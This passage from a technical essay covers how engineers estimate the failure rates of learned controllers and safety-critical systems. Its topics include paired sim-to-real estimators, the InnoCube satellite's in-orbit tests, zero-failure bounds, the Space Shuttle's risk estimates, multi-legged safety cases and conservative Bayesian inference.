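In the worked case the correlation ρ is 0.84, and unlimited simulation would raise the saving slightly, to about 3.5 times. If ρ were zero, simulation would give no saving.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the unscaled estimator to a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. They built a 3D model of each object from a photograph and placed it in a simulated copy of the workspace. To raise the correlation, they averaged each simulated result over slightly shifted starting positions, since a real placement is never exact.

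| Task | Paired trials | Correlation | Gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | same precision as 807 real drives |
| Arm trained on one object, tested on many (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| Arm trained on seven objects, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials |
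| Same arm, without the hardest position (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Walking robot, error in following speed commands (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | variance 0.3% lower |

The driving simulator reconstructs a recorded drive and replays it with the same driving software, so a close match is less surprising than for a simulator built from scratch. The two rows for the arm trained on seven objects show that the gain depended heavily on one starting position. Leaving that position out removed the large contrast between hard and easy trials, and the simulator could not predict the smaller differences that remained. For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network on some of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, partly because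 the pairs used for training could not also be used in the estimate.

The theorem behind the estimator assumes that the paired trials and the extra simulated ones come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this assumption. They had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated objects from an existing library, after removing those without a real counterpart. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the paired ones, the estimate will be too high, and the paired trials will not correct for it.

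The pairs also limit how precise the estimate can be. With 60 pairs, the arm's intervals stopped shrinking after roughly 500 extra simulated trials. For rare failures, the remaining uncertainty can be much larger than the failure rate. Suppose a simulated car crashes in one of 10,000 runs, and the car and the simulator agree in all of 100 pairs. They could still disagree in up to 3% of trials, so the real crash rate could be near 3%, however many more simulations the testers run. Luo and colleagues state that their method estimates averages and may miss what matters most for safety.

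Later studies have used the same idea in other settings. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired estimator to fine manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs by training a network to predict a trial's result from a description of its starting conditions. For an arm that stacks blocks, the network learned from 5,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. Its average prediction over 200 more photographs of real starting positions, taken without moving the arm, replaces the simulated success rate. The same kind of correction, calculated from real trials, removes the network's bias. The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came from a driving test in which a detailed simulator stood in for the real road. The samples in the final estimate must still come from the conditions of actual use.

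A high correlation across policies is a weaker result than agreement on single trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a network that generates a video predicting what will happen when a robot carries out a given series of actions. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. Over six policies with 90 sessions each, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is useful for choosing the best of the six, but a simulator that decided each trial by tossing a coin weighted to the policy's real success rate would also get the rates about right, even though its results would be unrelated to the real ones trial by trial. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for checks against paired real outcomes, and notes that one such evaluator reports agreement between policies but not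 between single trials.

### Blind spots

An error that shows up in the paired trials can be corrected. The hardest errors come from variables missing from the simulator. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, give the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained there treats an ambulance as a large white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in that simulator cannot help, because the two vehicles look identical to the controller but require different actions. The paper calls such a situation a *blind spot*.

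Suppose the example plant's actuator weakens as it heats up, falling to 30% of its cold strength after ten minutes of hard work, while the simulator has a single constant b for strength. Engineers tune b to match short tests with a cold actuator, find that b = 1 fits almost perfectly, and choose k = 3. Further tuning cannot reveal this weakening, because every value of b describes an actuator whose strength never changes. Six hundred one-step measurements with a cold actuator would not reveal it either, because they sample hundreds of positions and commands but only one temperature.

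Paired trials can reveal a variable missing from the simulator only if it affects the trials. If a car meets an ambulance on one drive in 1,000, the chance of meeting at least one in 138 paired drives is about 13%.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose using people to find blind spots. A person either watches the trained policy and corrects its unacceptable actions, or performs the task while the program records where the person acts differently. These labels are noisy because the same observation may be usually harmless but occasionally dangerous. A statistical procedure estimates the noise, and a classifier then predicts how likely each observation is to hide a dangerous situation. In use, the machine asks a person for help when that probability is high. Retraining the policy would not help, since pulling over for every large white car is dangerous too.

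The method predicted blind spots better than simpler methods in two game environments, but it was not tested on a physical machine. Corrections were generally more informative than demonstrations, which sometimes missed the errors that the policy would make. The approach assumes that blind spots correlate with something the machine can observe. For example, ambulances tend to be large and white. A controller that measures only x observes nothing that indicates the temperature of its actuator. The person also has to be watching when the dangerous situation occurs, so a rare one may require a long period of supervision.

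## Real-world tests and how much they can show

As with paired trials, any test on the real machine can reveal a variable missing from the simulator only if that variable affects the machine where and when the test takes place. The first tests of a neural network that controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit revealed several such variables but not others.

### A learned controller in orbit

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin that went into orbit in January 2025. It turns using three *reaction wheels*, motor-driven flywheels that rotate the satellite one way as they speed up the other way. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe a network that commands the wheels once a second. They trained it entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's moments of inertia at random by up to 15%.

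On 30 October 2025 the network brought the satellite within 1° of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the record. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) describes this as the first time an AI has controlled a satellite in orbit. An earlier project on a European Space Agency satellite tested full AI control only in simulation and on the ground.

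The real satellite differed from the simulated one in several ways. After power-up, each wheel takes a random time of up to about 20 seconds to start responding to commands. At low speeds the wheels sometimes don't respond, and their measured speed can jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute (rpm). The operators had also tightened the safety limits shortly before the first test, so the wheels could change speed by only 50 rpm per second, compared with 336 in training. In a test on 13 December the three wheels started responding one after another, and the satellite still settled within 1° of its target. On 8 December one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds, which delayed settling.

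The team could have added the wheels' behaviour to the simulator and retrained the network, but chose not to, to show that the network works without this step. This makes the tests better evidence about unforeseen conditions than a simulated test with a held-out fault, because the faults came from the hardware and not from the experimenters' choices.

A satellite tolerates delay well, however, because it keeps turning at about the same rate when nothing controls it. A wheel that starts 20 seconds late does little more than delay the manoeuvre. In the example plant, with one second as the unit of time, an error would grow nearly 500 million-fold in those 20 seconds. InnoCube also has a monitor that switches the controller off if the satellite turns faster than 20° per second. The satellite can then tumble safely, since it has solar panels on every long side, but an unstable aircraft has no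 safe uncontrolled state.

The tests also left out anything longer than 15 minutes, the operators' limit for an experiment. Small steady torques gradually spin up the wheels until they have no capacity left, and the original design included a second network to unload them using magnetic coils. Testing that network would have taken more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but the satellite stays in contact with the ground station for at most 12 minutes, so the team flew without it.

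The accuracy figures would also miss pointing errors caused by inaccurate gyroscopes, because both the controller and the experimenters worked out the satellite's orientation by adding up gyroscope readings. If a gyroscope had a constant error of 0.01° per second, the satellite would drift 2.8° off target in 276 seconds while the logged error stayed near zero. Djebko and colleagues state that they measured only relative control performance, so the tests provide little evidence about pointing with a faulty sensor.

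### Hours without a failure

For a machine that runs continuously, the zero-failure bound uses hours instead of runs. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for n hours without one is e^(−λn), so n failure-free hours support a rate below 3/n at 95% confidence. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n.

Flight-critical systems on civil aircraft are usually required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Supporting that rate through flight testing takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand. Testing is practical for less demanding targets. If a delivery drone may fail once in 10,000 hours, 100 drones can complete the necessary 30,000 failure-free hours in under two weeks of continuous flight.

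Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, puts the same limit in another way. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seemed equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If little was known beforehand about its failure rate, a system that has run for 100 hours without failing has a 91% chance of surviving another 10 hours, but only an even chance of surviving another 100. Good prior reasons to expect a low failure rate justify a higher estimate, which then depends as much on the strength of those reasons as on the test.

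Like the bound for simulated runs, the 3/n rule holds only while the conditions and the controller stay the same. Littlewood explains that in a safety-critical system even correcting a fault should restart the count, because the correction may introduce a worse fault and the earlier record gives no limit on how much worse. Retraining a neural network can change its output in every situation, including those it handled well before. After the first manoeuvre, InnoCube's team retrained its network to respect the new safety limits, so that manoeuvre is evidence about an earlier controller.

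### Butler and Finelli on very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether anything can shorten reliability tests. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a test of one copy of the system would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

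Engineers might try to shorten the wait by using the failures found during development. They test a program, correct the fault behind each failure, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict the rate of the final version. Butler and Finelli applied such a curve to data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second because the remaining faults would be so rare. For the other five, the wait for the last fault would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

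Littlewood explains this with data on large IBM systems that Edward Adams published in 1984. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running. For one of the products, Adams's figures imply that this third caused less than 1% of the failures, while the most active 0.7% of faults caused over 40%. Testing finds the active faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures.

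Redundancy is the other possible shortcut. Suppose three teams each write their own version of the program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Testers can check each version's rate of one in a million, so voting seems to avoid the long test if the failures are independent.

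The calculation depends entirely on independence. Butler and Finelli show that without it, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testers can only establish independence by measuring how often two versions fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the system failures they wanted to avoid measuring. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

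Where joint failures are frequent enough to measure, experiments have found more of them than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the excess was large enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Three networks trained in one simulator would probably share even more failures, since anything the simulator omits is missing from the training of all three. The two-channel argument for Sizewell B avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether a simple backup is perfect, not on whether the two channels fail independently.

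Butler and Finelli's result concerns what testing can demonstrate before a system goes into use, and a system may well be better than anyone can show. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners have borne out the claims engineers made beforehand, but that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first launch failed.

### What field tests of controllers support

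Most physical tests of learned controllers are far too small to establish even the moderate failure rates. The table gives the highest failure rate consistent with each count at 95% confidence.

| Real test | Trials | Failures | Failure rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube's first manoeuvre | 1 | 0 | below 95% |
| Drone between opposing blowers, Choi and colleagues | 20 | 4 | below 40% |
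| Drone with both blowers pushing the same way, Choi and colleagues | 20 | 7 | below 56% |
| Quadruped reaching a goal, Akella and colleagues | 10 | 0 | below 26% |
| X-15-3 flights before the accident | 64 | 0 | below 4.6% |

Only the first three rows concern neural networks, but the same arithmetic applies to any controller. The X-15-3 row shows that a long series of successes may mean little, since the next flight was fatal.

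The table does not show how varied the conditions were. Choi and colleagues chose the positions of the blowers, and neither they nor Akella and colleagues broke a part of the robot during a run. InnoCube's operators chose the targets and the times, but the faults in the wheels were unplanned. To learn about a jammed control surface from real tests, testers must either jam one deliberately, as Xargay and colleagues did in their earlier flights with L1 control, or wait for one to jam.

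Legged robots have been tested in harder conditions outdoors, but test hours add up slowly. Four hours of walking without a fall is only enough evidence to conclude that a robot falls less than once every 80 minutes on average. Ordinary use may also never produce the conditions most dangerous for a particular controller, such as the combination of small errors an adversary used to unbalance the DARPA competition robot.

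Robotaxis can collect far more experience, since a fleet drives for most of the day. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Minor collisions are much more common, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner, but a low rate of minor collisions does not establish a low rate of deaths. Most of the miles also come from a few cities, and operators update the software as the miles accumulate. Adding up the miles driven by successive versions is reasonable only if the updates have not made rare failures more likely, and there are too few rare failures to check that.

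### Estimating kinds of failure not yet seen

A record with some failures in it can indicate how many kinds are still missing. Suppose that engineers log 40 failures of a drone fleet and sort them by kind, such as a loose connector or icing. Twelve of the kinds appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing rule*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, takes the share of failures whose kind appeared only once:

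chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ 12/40 = 30%

To see why, we can remove each of the 40 failures from the log in turn and check whether its kind occurs among the other 39. For 12 of them it does not, because they are the only ones of their kind. So in 12 cases out of 40, the removed failure would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 39.

The algebra confirms it. Let p be the probability that a failure is of a particular kind. In N failures, the chance that this kind appears exactly once is N p (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives

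sum of p (1 − p)^(N−1)

which is the average chance that the next failure is of a kind absent from the first N − 1. No one needs to know how many kinds exist or how likely each one is.

The estimate is rough for a short log. If five other kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual 95% interval runs from about 9% to 51%. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The failures are independent. If one bad batch of connectors causes ten failures, they should count as one event.
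- The next failures come from the same machines in the same conditions. A log from summer flights does not allow for ice.
- The log is complete, including failures that a backup or a pilot caught in time.
- The engineers decide sensibly what counts as one kind. If they separate every connector by position, many more kinds appear only once, and the estimate rises.

Engineers normally correct the faults they find, which breaks the second assumption, but the rule is still useful when expressed as a rate. If the 40 failures occurred in 10,000 hours, unseen kinds cause about 12 failures in 10,000 hours. If the engineers then remove every kind they have seen without introducing new faults, only the unseen kinds remain, and the expected failure rate drops from 40 to about 12 in 10,000 hours.

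"New" here means absent from the log. The designers may have foreseen a kind of failure that the log doesn't contain, so the 30% is not the share of unknown unknowns. The rule also doesn't estimate how severe the new failures will be. If the log contains no failures, the rule gives no estimate, and only the 3/n limit can be used.

### The Space Shuttle's early risk estimates

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights killed their crews. It is a good case for comparing early risk analysis with later experience, because analysts estimated the risk repeatedly and NASA eventually went back and recalculated it. Most of the figures below come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett). The managers' and engineers' figures come from a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*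 (Westgard, 2011), and the figure from just after the Challenger accident comes from *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (Los Angeles Times).

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers, early 1980s | about 1 in 100 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
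| SERA Inc., 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Study just after the Challenger accident in 1986 | 1 in 78 |
| NASA's first detailed analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA's full analyses, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Recalculated later for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

The estimates from 1995 onwards describe a Shuttle that NASA had already improved, so only the earlier ones can be compared directly with the last row. The recalculated figure is over 8,000 times the managers' estimate and about eight times the engineers'. The closest early estimate came from the analysts who made more use of failure data.

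The flight record before the accident could not have shown which risk estimate was right. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and 24 successes support only a loss rate below about 12%. Even at a true risk of 1 in 10, the probability of 24 straight successes is 8%, which would be lucky but not astonishing. The accident itself practically refuted the managers' figure, under which the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights was 0.025%. It is only weak evidence for choosing between the other two estimates, because the probability of a loss within 25 flights is 22% at a risk of 1 in 100 and 93% at 1 in 10.

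The retrospective figures come from a model, a *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list the sequences of events that lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each from data on the parts, and add up the probabilities. A sequence that nobody lists adds nothing to the total. NASA's later model included the lessons of both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what it would have given without them by putting back lower risk values for the booster seals that destroyed Challenger and the falling foam that destroyed Columbia in 2003. By their estimate, the true risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what a careful analysis would have found at the time. This factor depends on one analyst's choice of replacement values.

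*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, and sometimes rose. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, more debris hit the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that total risk rose by about 80%. The 87 successful flights between the two accidents therefore don't meet the 3/n rule's requirement that the machine stay unchanged.

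They classify the risks behind both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but earlier successes had made them overconfident, and the models of foam damage had not been validated over the full range of flight conditions. The Shuttle is therefore better evidence for collecting minor anomalies during tests and taking them seriously than for any estimate of unknown unknowns.

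Other machines show similar gaps, though of varying size. Of 75 early launches of 15 rocket types, 21 (28%) failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that initial total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, three times for the American Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta, which reused an older rocket's design with its early faults removed. Most of these rockets had no risk assessments, so the ratios are inferred from the failure curves. The comparison for nuclear power stations uses an actual prediction, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, from the first full risk study. The world's reactors had three in about 15,000, roughly four times that rate.

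Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding a branch for unknown causes to the analysis and sizing it from the record of similar machines. If known and unknown causes are independent, the total probability of failure is

P_total = P_known + P_unknown − P_known × P_unknown

Suppose an analysis of a new rocket puts its chance of failing from known causes at 1 in 500 per launch, while the best rockets in history have failed about once in 200 launches. If the new rocket is only as reliable as those, its chance of failing from unknown causes is about 1 in 330 per launch. Estimating unknown risks this way requires a record of similar machines, and for learned flight controllers that record is still short.

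The factor of five therefore should not be applied to a learned controller. The Shuttle's gap came from physical damage in a new launch system and from an organisation under pressure to fly, which have little to do with how many situations a neural network has not been tested in. The conditions that Benjamin and colleagues associate with large gaps do carry over: new technology, parts that interact in unplanned ways, use beyond the range of earlier experience, and tight schedules. A learned controller on a long-established aircraft meets at least the first of these conditions, even though decades of faults have already been removed from the hardware.

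## Combining proofs, simulations and real tests in one safety argument

Real tests of practical length can support only claims of moderately low failure rates, and proofs and simulations apply to a model of the machine. Engineers therefore justify a critical system by combining several kinds of evidence in one *safety case*, a document that uses the evidence to support a claim such as "this controller causes the loss of the aircraft on fewer than one flight in 10,000". Each line of evidence is called a *leg* of the argument. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives two British examples. A defence standard for software suggested one leg of logical proof and another of statistical testing. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about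 the finished system.

Engineers add a second line of evidence to a safety argument to cover the weaknesses of the first, much as a designer adds a backup controller. How much confidence the second line adds depends mainly on whether one mistake could undermine both.

### Doubt about assumptions

Suppose that a protection system handles 4,603 random demands, occasions on which it has to act, without a failure. Testers who knew nothing about it beforehand can then be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the test demands resemble real ones. Let e be the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumptions hold, here 1%, and let q be the probability that the assumptions are false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever an assumption is false, the total doubt is at most

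e(1 − q) + q

With q also at 1%, the doubt is about 2%. More demands reduce e, but the total never falls below q.

For a proof, e is zero because the claim follows with certainty from the assumptions, so the doubt is q. If a proof is combined with a test campaign, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false and the tests either rest on a false assumption too or passed by luck. If q is 10% for each leg and e is 10% for the tests, the tests alone give 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood's formulas give the following for the two legs together.

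| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Two test campaigns | Proof and test campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 81% | 90% |

The top row gives the chance that both assumptions are false if they are independent. In the bottom row, they are always false together, so the second leg adds nothing. A proof about dx/dt = x + u + d and a simulation of the same equation both leave out actuator lags, so they belong in the bottom row for that error. The simulation may still reveal other mistakes, such as an error in the controller's code.

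Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever completely independent. Engineers who find that their test flights did not resemble real use, for example, should also wonder whether they understood the requirements used in the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, in which rival laboratories were overconfident about their accuracy despite checking one another's work for over a century.

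The legs can also contradict each other. A single failure in the tests refutes the claim that the system has no faults, however good the proof looked. The tests alone may still support the weaker claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 demands, since one failure and 6,635 successes also give 99% confidence in that rate.

### When good results lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled one assessor's beliefs in full. The assessor is unsure of the program's failure rate, and of whether the specification used in the proof and the *oracle*, which testers use to decide whether a test succeeded, are correct. For a drone, the specification might be a list of permitted angles and speeds, and the oracle a script that reads the flight log. The assessor cautiously assumes that a proof against a wrong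 specification always succeeds and that a wrong oracle always reports a pass.

In one example, the proof alone and the tests alone each leave a 12% doubt that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and together they leave 4.5%. In another, the assessor gives the specification a 20% chance of being wrong. With the same program, proof and number of tests, the combined doubt is 0.02% if the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, would be right in all the cases where the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it would be wrong in all of them.

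Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which successful tests lower confidence. In one, an assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor had expected a rate of around one in 2,500, and so about seven failures. Seeing none would be so unlikely with a working oracle that the assessor's probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%. This lowers confidence in the program because the assessor also believes that a wrong oracle tends to go with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a worse program.

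A successful proof can also lower confidence. Another assessor is 99.96% confident after 10,006 failure-free tests, but only 96.7% confident after a proof then succeeds. This assessor had given the program only a 1% chance of being perfect even if the specification was correct, so the proof would almost certainly have failed with a correct specification but could succeed with a wrong one. Its success therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

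A machine that works as long as either of its two channels works is at least as reliable as the better channel, but these examples show that a two-part argument can be weaker than its stronger part. Littlewood and Wright consider some of the beliefs in the examples unrealistic and do not say whether real experts hold similar ones. The reasoning is sound, though, and engineers use it informally. If a controller that should fail now and then passes every simulated run, a sensible engineer first checks the program that scores the runs. Such a program can be wrong in practice. InnoCube's logged pointing error, for example, would have stayed near zero even with a drifting gyroscope. When the claim is that the system never fails, however, a pass can only support it, because a perfect system passes every test.

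### A proof and 99 flights

The effect of a flight record on a proof is easy to calculate if we allow only two cases. Either the proof's assumptions hold for the real machine, and it never fails, or they do not, and it fails on a fraction p of flights. Let q be the probability of the second case before any flights. In the first case, n flights without a failure were certain. In the second, they had a probability of (1 − p)^n. Bayes' theorem weights the two cases accordingly, and the chance that the next flight fails is

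q p (1 − p)^n / (1 − q + q (1 − p)^n)

Since p is unknown, we assume the value that makes this chance largest. A large p would probably have caused a failure during the n flights, and a tiny p makes a failure on the next flight unlikely, so the worst value lies in between.

| Probability q that the assumptions are false | Worst value of p | Chance that the next flight fails after 99 successes, at most |
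|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.002% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

If q is 100%, the formula reduces to p and gives no limit. Someone who doesn't trust the proof at all can use only the 3/n rule, which for 99 flights supports a failure rate below 3%.

Adding a million simulated flights that use the same assumptions as the proof doesn't change q. The assumptions hold in the simulator because someone wrote them into it, so the simulated flights succeed whether or not the assumptions hold for the real machine. Their success is equally probable in both cases, so it isn't evidence for either.

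A test changes q only if its result depends on whether the assumptions hold. Suppose a bench test of the actuator would expose a wrong model nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, q falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and the risk on the next flight falls tenfold. The same reduction would take nearly 900 more flights without a failure.

The flights also give much stronger evidence about the near future than about the distant future. The following limits are for q = 5% after 99 successes.

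| Further flights | Chance of at least one failure, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 99 | 1.3% |
| 990 | 3.6% |
| any number | 5% |

Without the 99 flights, the limit would be 5% in every row. That record therefore greatly lowers the limit for the next few flights but hardly changes it for a long service life. A fault that causes a failure on one flight in 10,000 would almost certainly not have appeared in 99 flights, but it will almost certainly appear if the fleet flies long enough.

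### Conservative Bayesian inference

This calculation is a simple case of *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI). Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates before testing. Few assessors can justify one. They may be able to justify a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million", but infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Choosing one for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can largely determine the result when the tests contain few or no failures. CBI instead gives the least favourable result among all the priors consistent with the statement.

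Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this for any number of such statements when the claim is about surviving the next m demands. The worst prior always puts all its probability on a few single values, as the two-case calculation does with zero and p. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. In the example above, the worst value of p is 1% for the next flight but about 0.24% for the next 990 flights. Using 1% for the next 990 flights would give a 1.9% chance of failure, about half the true limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn of the same mistake, which always makes the result too optimistic.

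Zhao and colleagues used CBI to calculate how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a self-driving car kills no more often than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and before any road tests the assessor states how confident they are that the car meets this goal.

| Starting point | Miles without a death |
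|---|---|
| 90% confident that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the car meets the goal | 476 million |
| Classical count without a prior, by the RAND Corporation | 275 million |

These figures depend on how much the miles must raise the assessor's odds that the car meets the goal. An assessor who is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the miles only have to roughly double the odds. An assessor who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 171. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver, so each failure-free mile is very weak evidence against that possibility.

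The saving from 275 to 69 million miles therefore comes from the initial confidence of 90%. If only 10% were justified, the same 69 million miles would raise it to about 19%. Zhao and colleagues suggest several grounds for high initial confidence: simulations, experience with similar systems, and above all simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. No number of miles can support a claim that the car is better than the goal, because the assessor has not stated any belief about how much better it might be.

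A death greatly increases the mileage needed. After one death, showing a fatality rate below 4.12 per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles under conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), and 1.15 billion under the common alternative of treating every rate as equally likely beforehand. Under either method, such a claim cannot be supported before a large fleet is on the road.

### Flights that are not independent

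The formulas so far assume that flights are independent. In practice, bad weather can cause a series of failures, and an internal error can persist from one run to the next. Suppose that 100 successful flights took place over ten days, ten a day, and that each day's weather decides the outcome of all ten flights. The record then contains ten independent results instead of 100. With q = 5%, the first flight on the eleventh day has a failure probability of up to 0.18%, about nine times the figure for independent flights.

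Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended CBI to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They found that if assessors' confidence before testing is below a certain minimum, a long run of successes eventually lowers it further. The reason is similar to the one for the broken oracle. A machine whose failures come in long clusters can also produce a long run of successes. The longer the run, the more plausible this explanation becomes compared with a good machine that still has a small chance of failing on each test. A few isolated failures can then give more confidence than none, since they show that one failure does not lead to another.

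Salako and Zhao also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim, and that assuming independence between tests sometimes does no harm. The practical remedy for dependence is to spread tests over different days, places and machines, so that no single condition determines a large share of the results.

### What the log leaves out

A test record can also mislead because it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which of these failures occurred, but a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

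If the monitor never fails, the two logs support the same claim after the same number of decisions. After a single failure, the confidence they support can differ completely. Suppose an assessor believes that the total failure rate can't be zero but has no evidence about how it divides between needless interventions and missed dangers. If the detailed log shows a needless intervention, the assessor can't rule out that good monitors almost never intervene needlessly and that nearly all their rare failures are missed dangers. A good monitor would then practically never have produced this failure, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no later run of successes restores it. With the coarse log, the same assessor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of successes, but this is too optimistic because the confidence returns only if the log omits the kind of failure. An assessor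 who can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure avoids the drop to zero.

Detailed evidence is hard to get, partly because an intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor brakes and the car stays safe, nobody has observed what would have happened without braking. Analysts have to reconstruct that from the recorded data, usually in a simulator. Conclusions from real driving therefore often depend on a simulator too, and a simulator error can lead analysts to count a needless intervention as a success.

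### New places and new versions

Most machines end up working in conditions they were not tested in, and most learned controllers change after testing. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe there as a human driver. The company then moves the car to a second city, which it believes is no more dangerous.

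| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death, in the second city |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than the car needed in the first city because the assessor began there with 90% confidence that the car was very safe. For the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the first. Driving far more miles in the first city also eventually weakens the case for the second. If the car does almost impossibly well there, the worst-case explanation is that the first city is exceptionally easy.

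The same arithmetic applies to a new version of the software in the same city. It is hard to be 99% confident that a retrained network is no worse than the old version, and the evidence for that confidence has to come from something other than the old version's flights.

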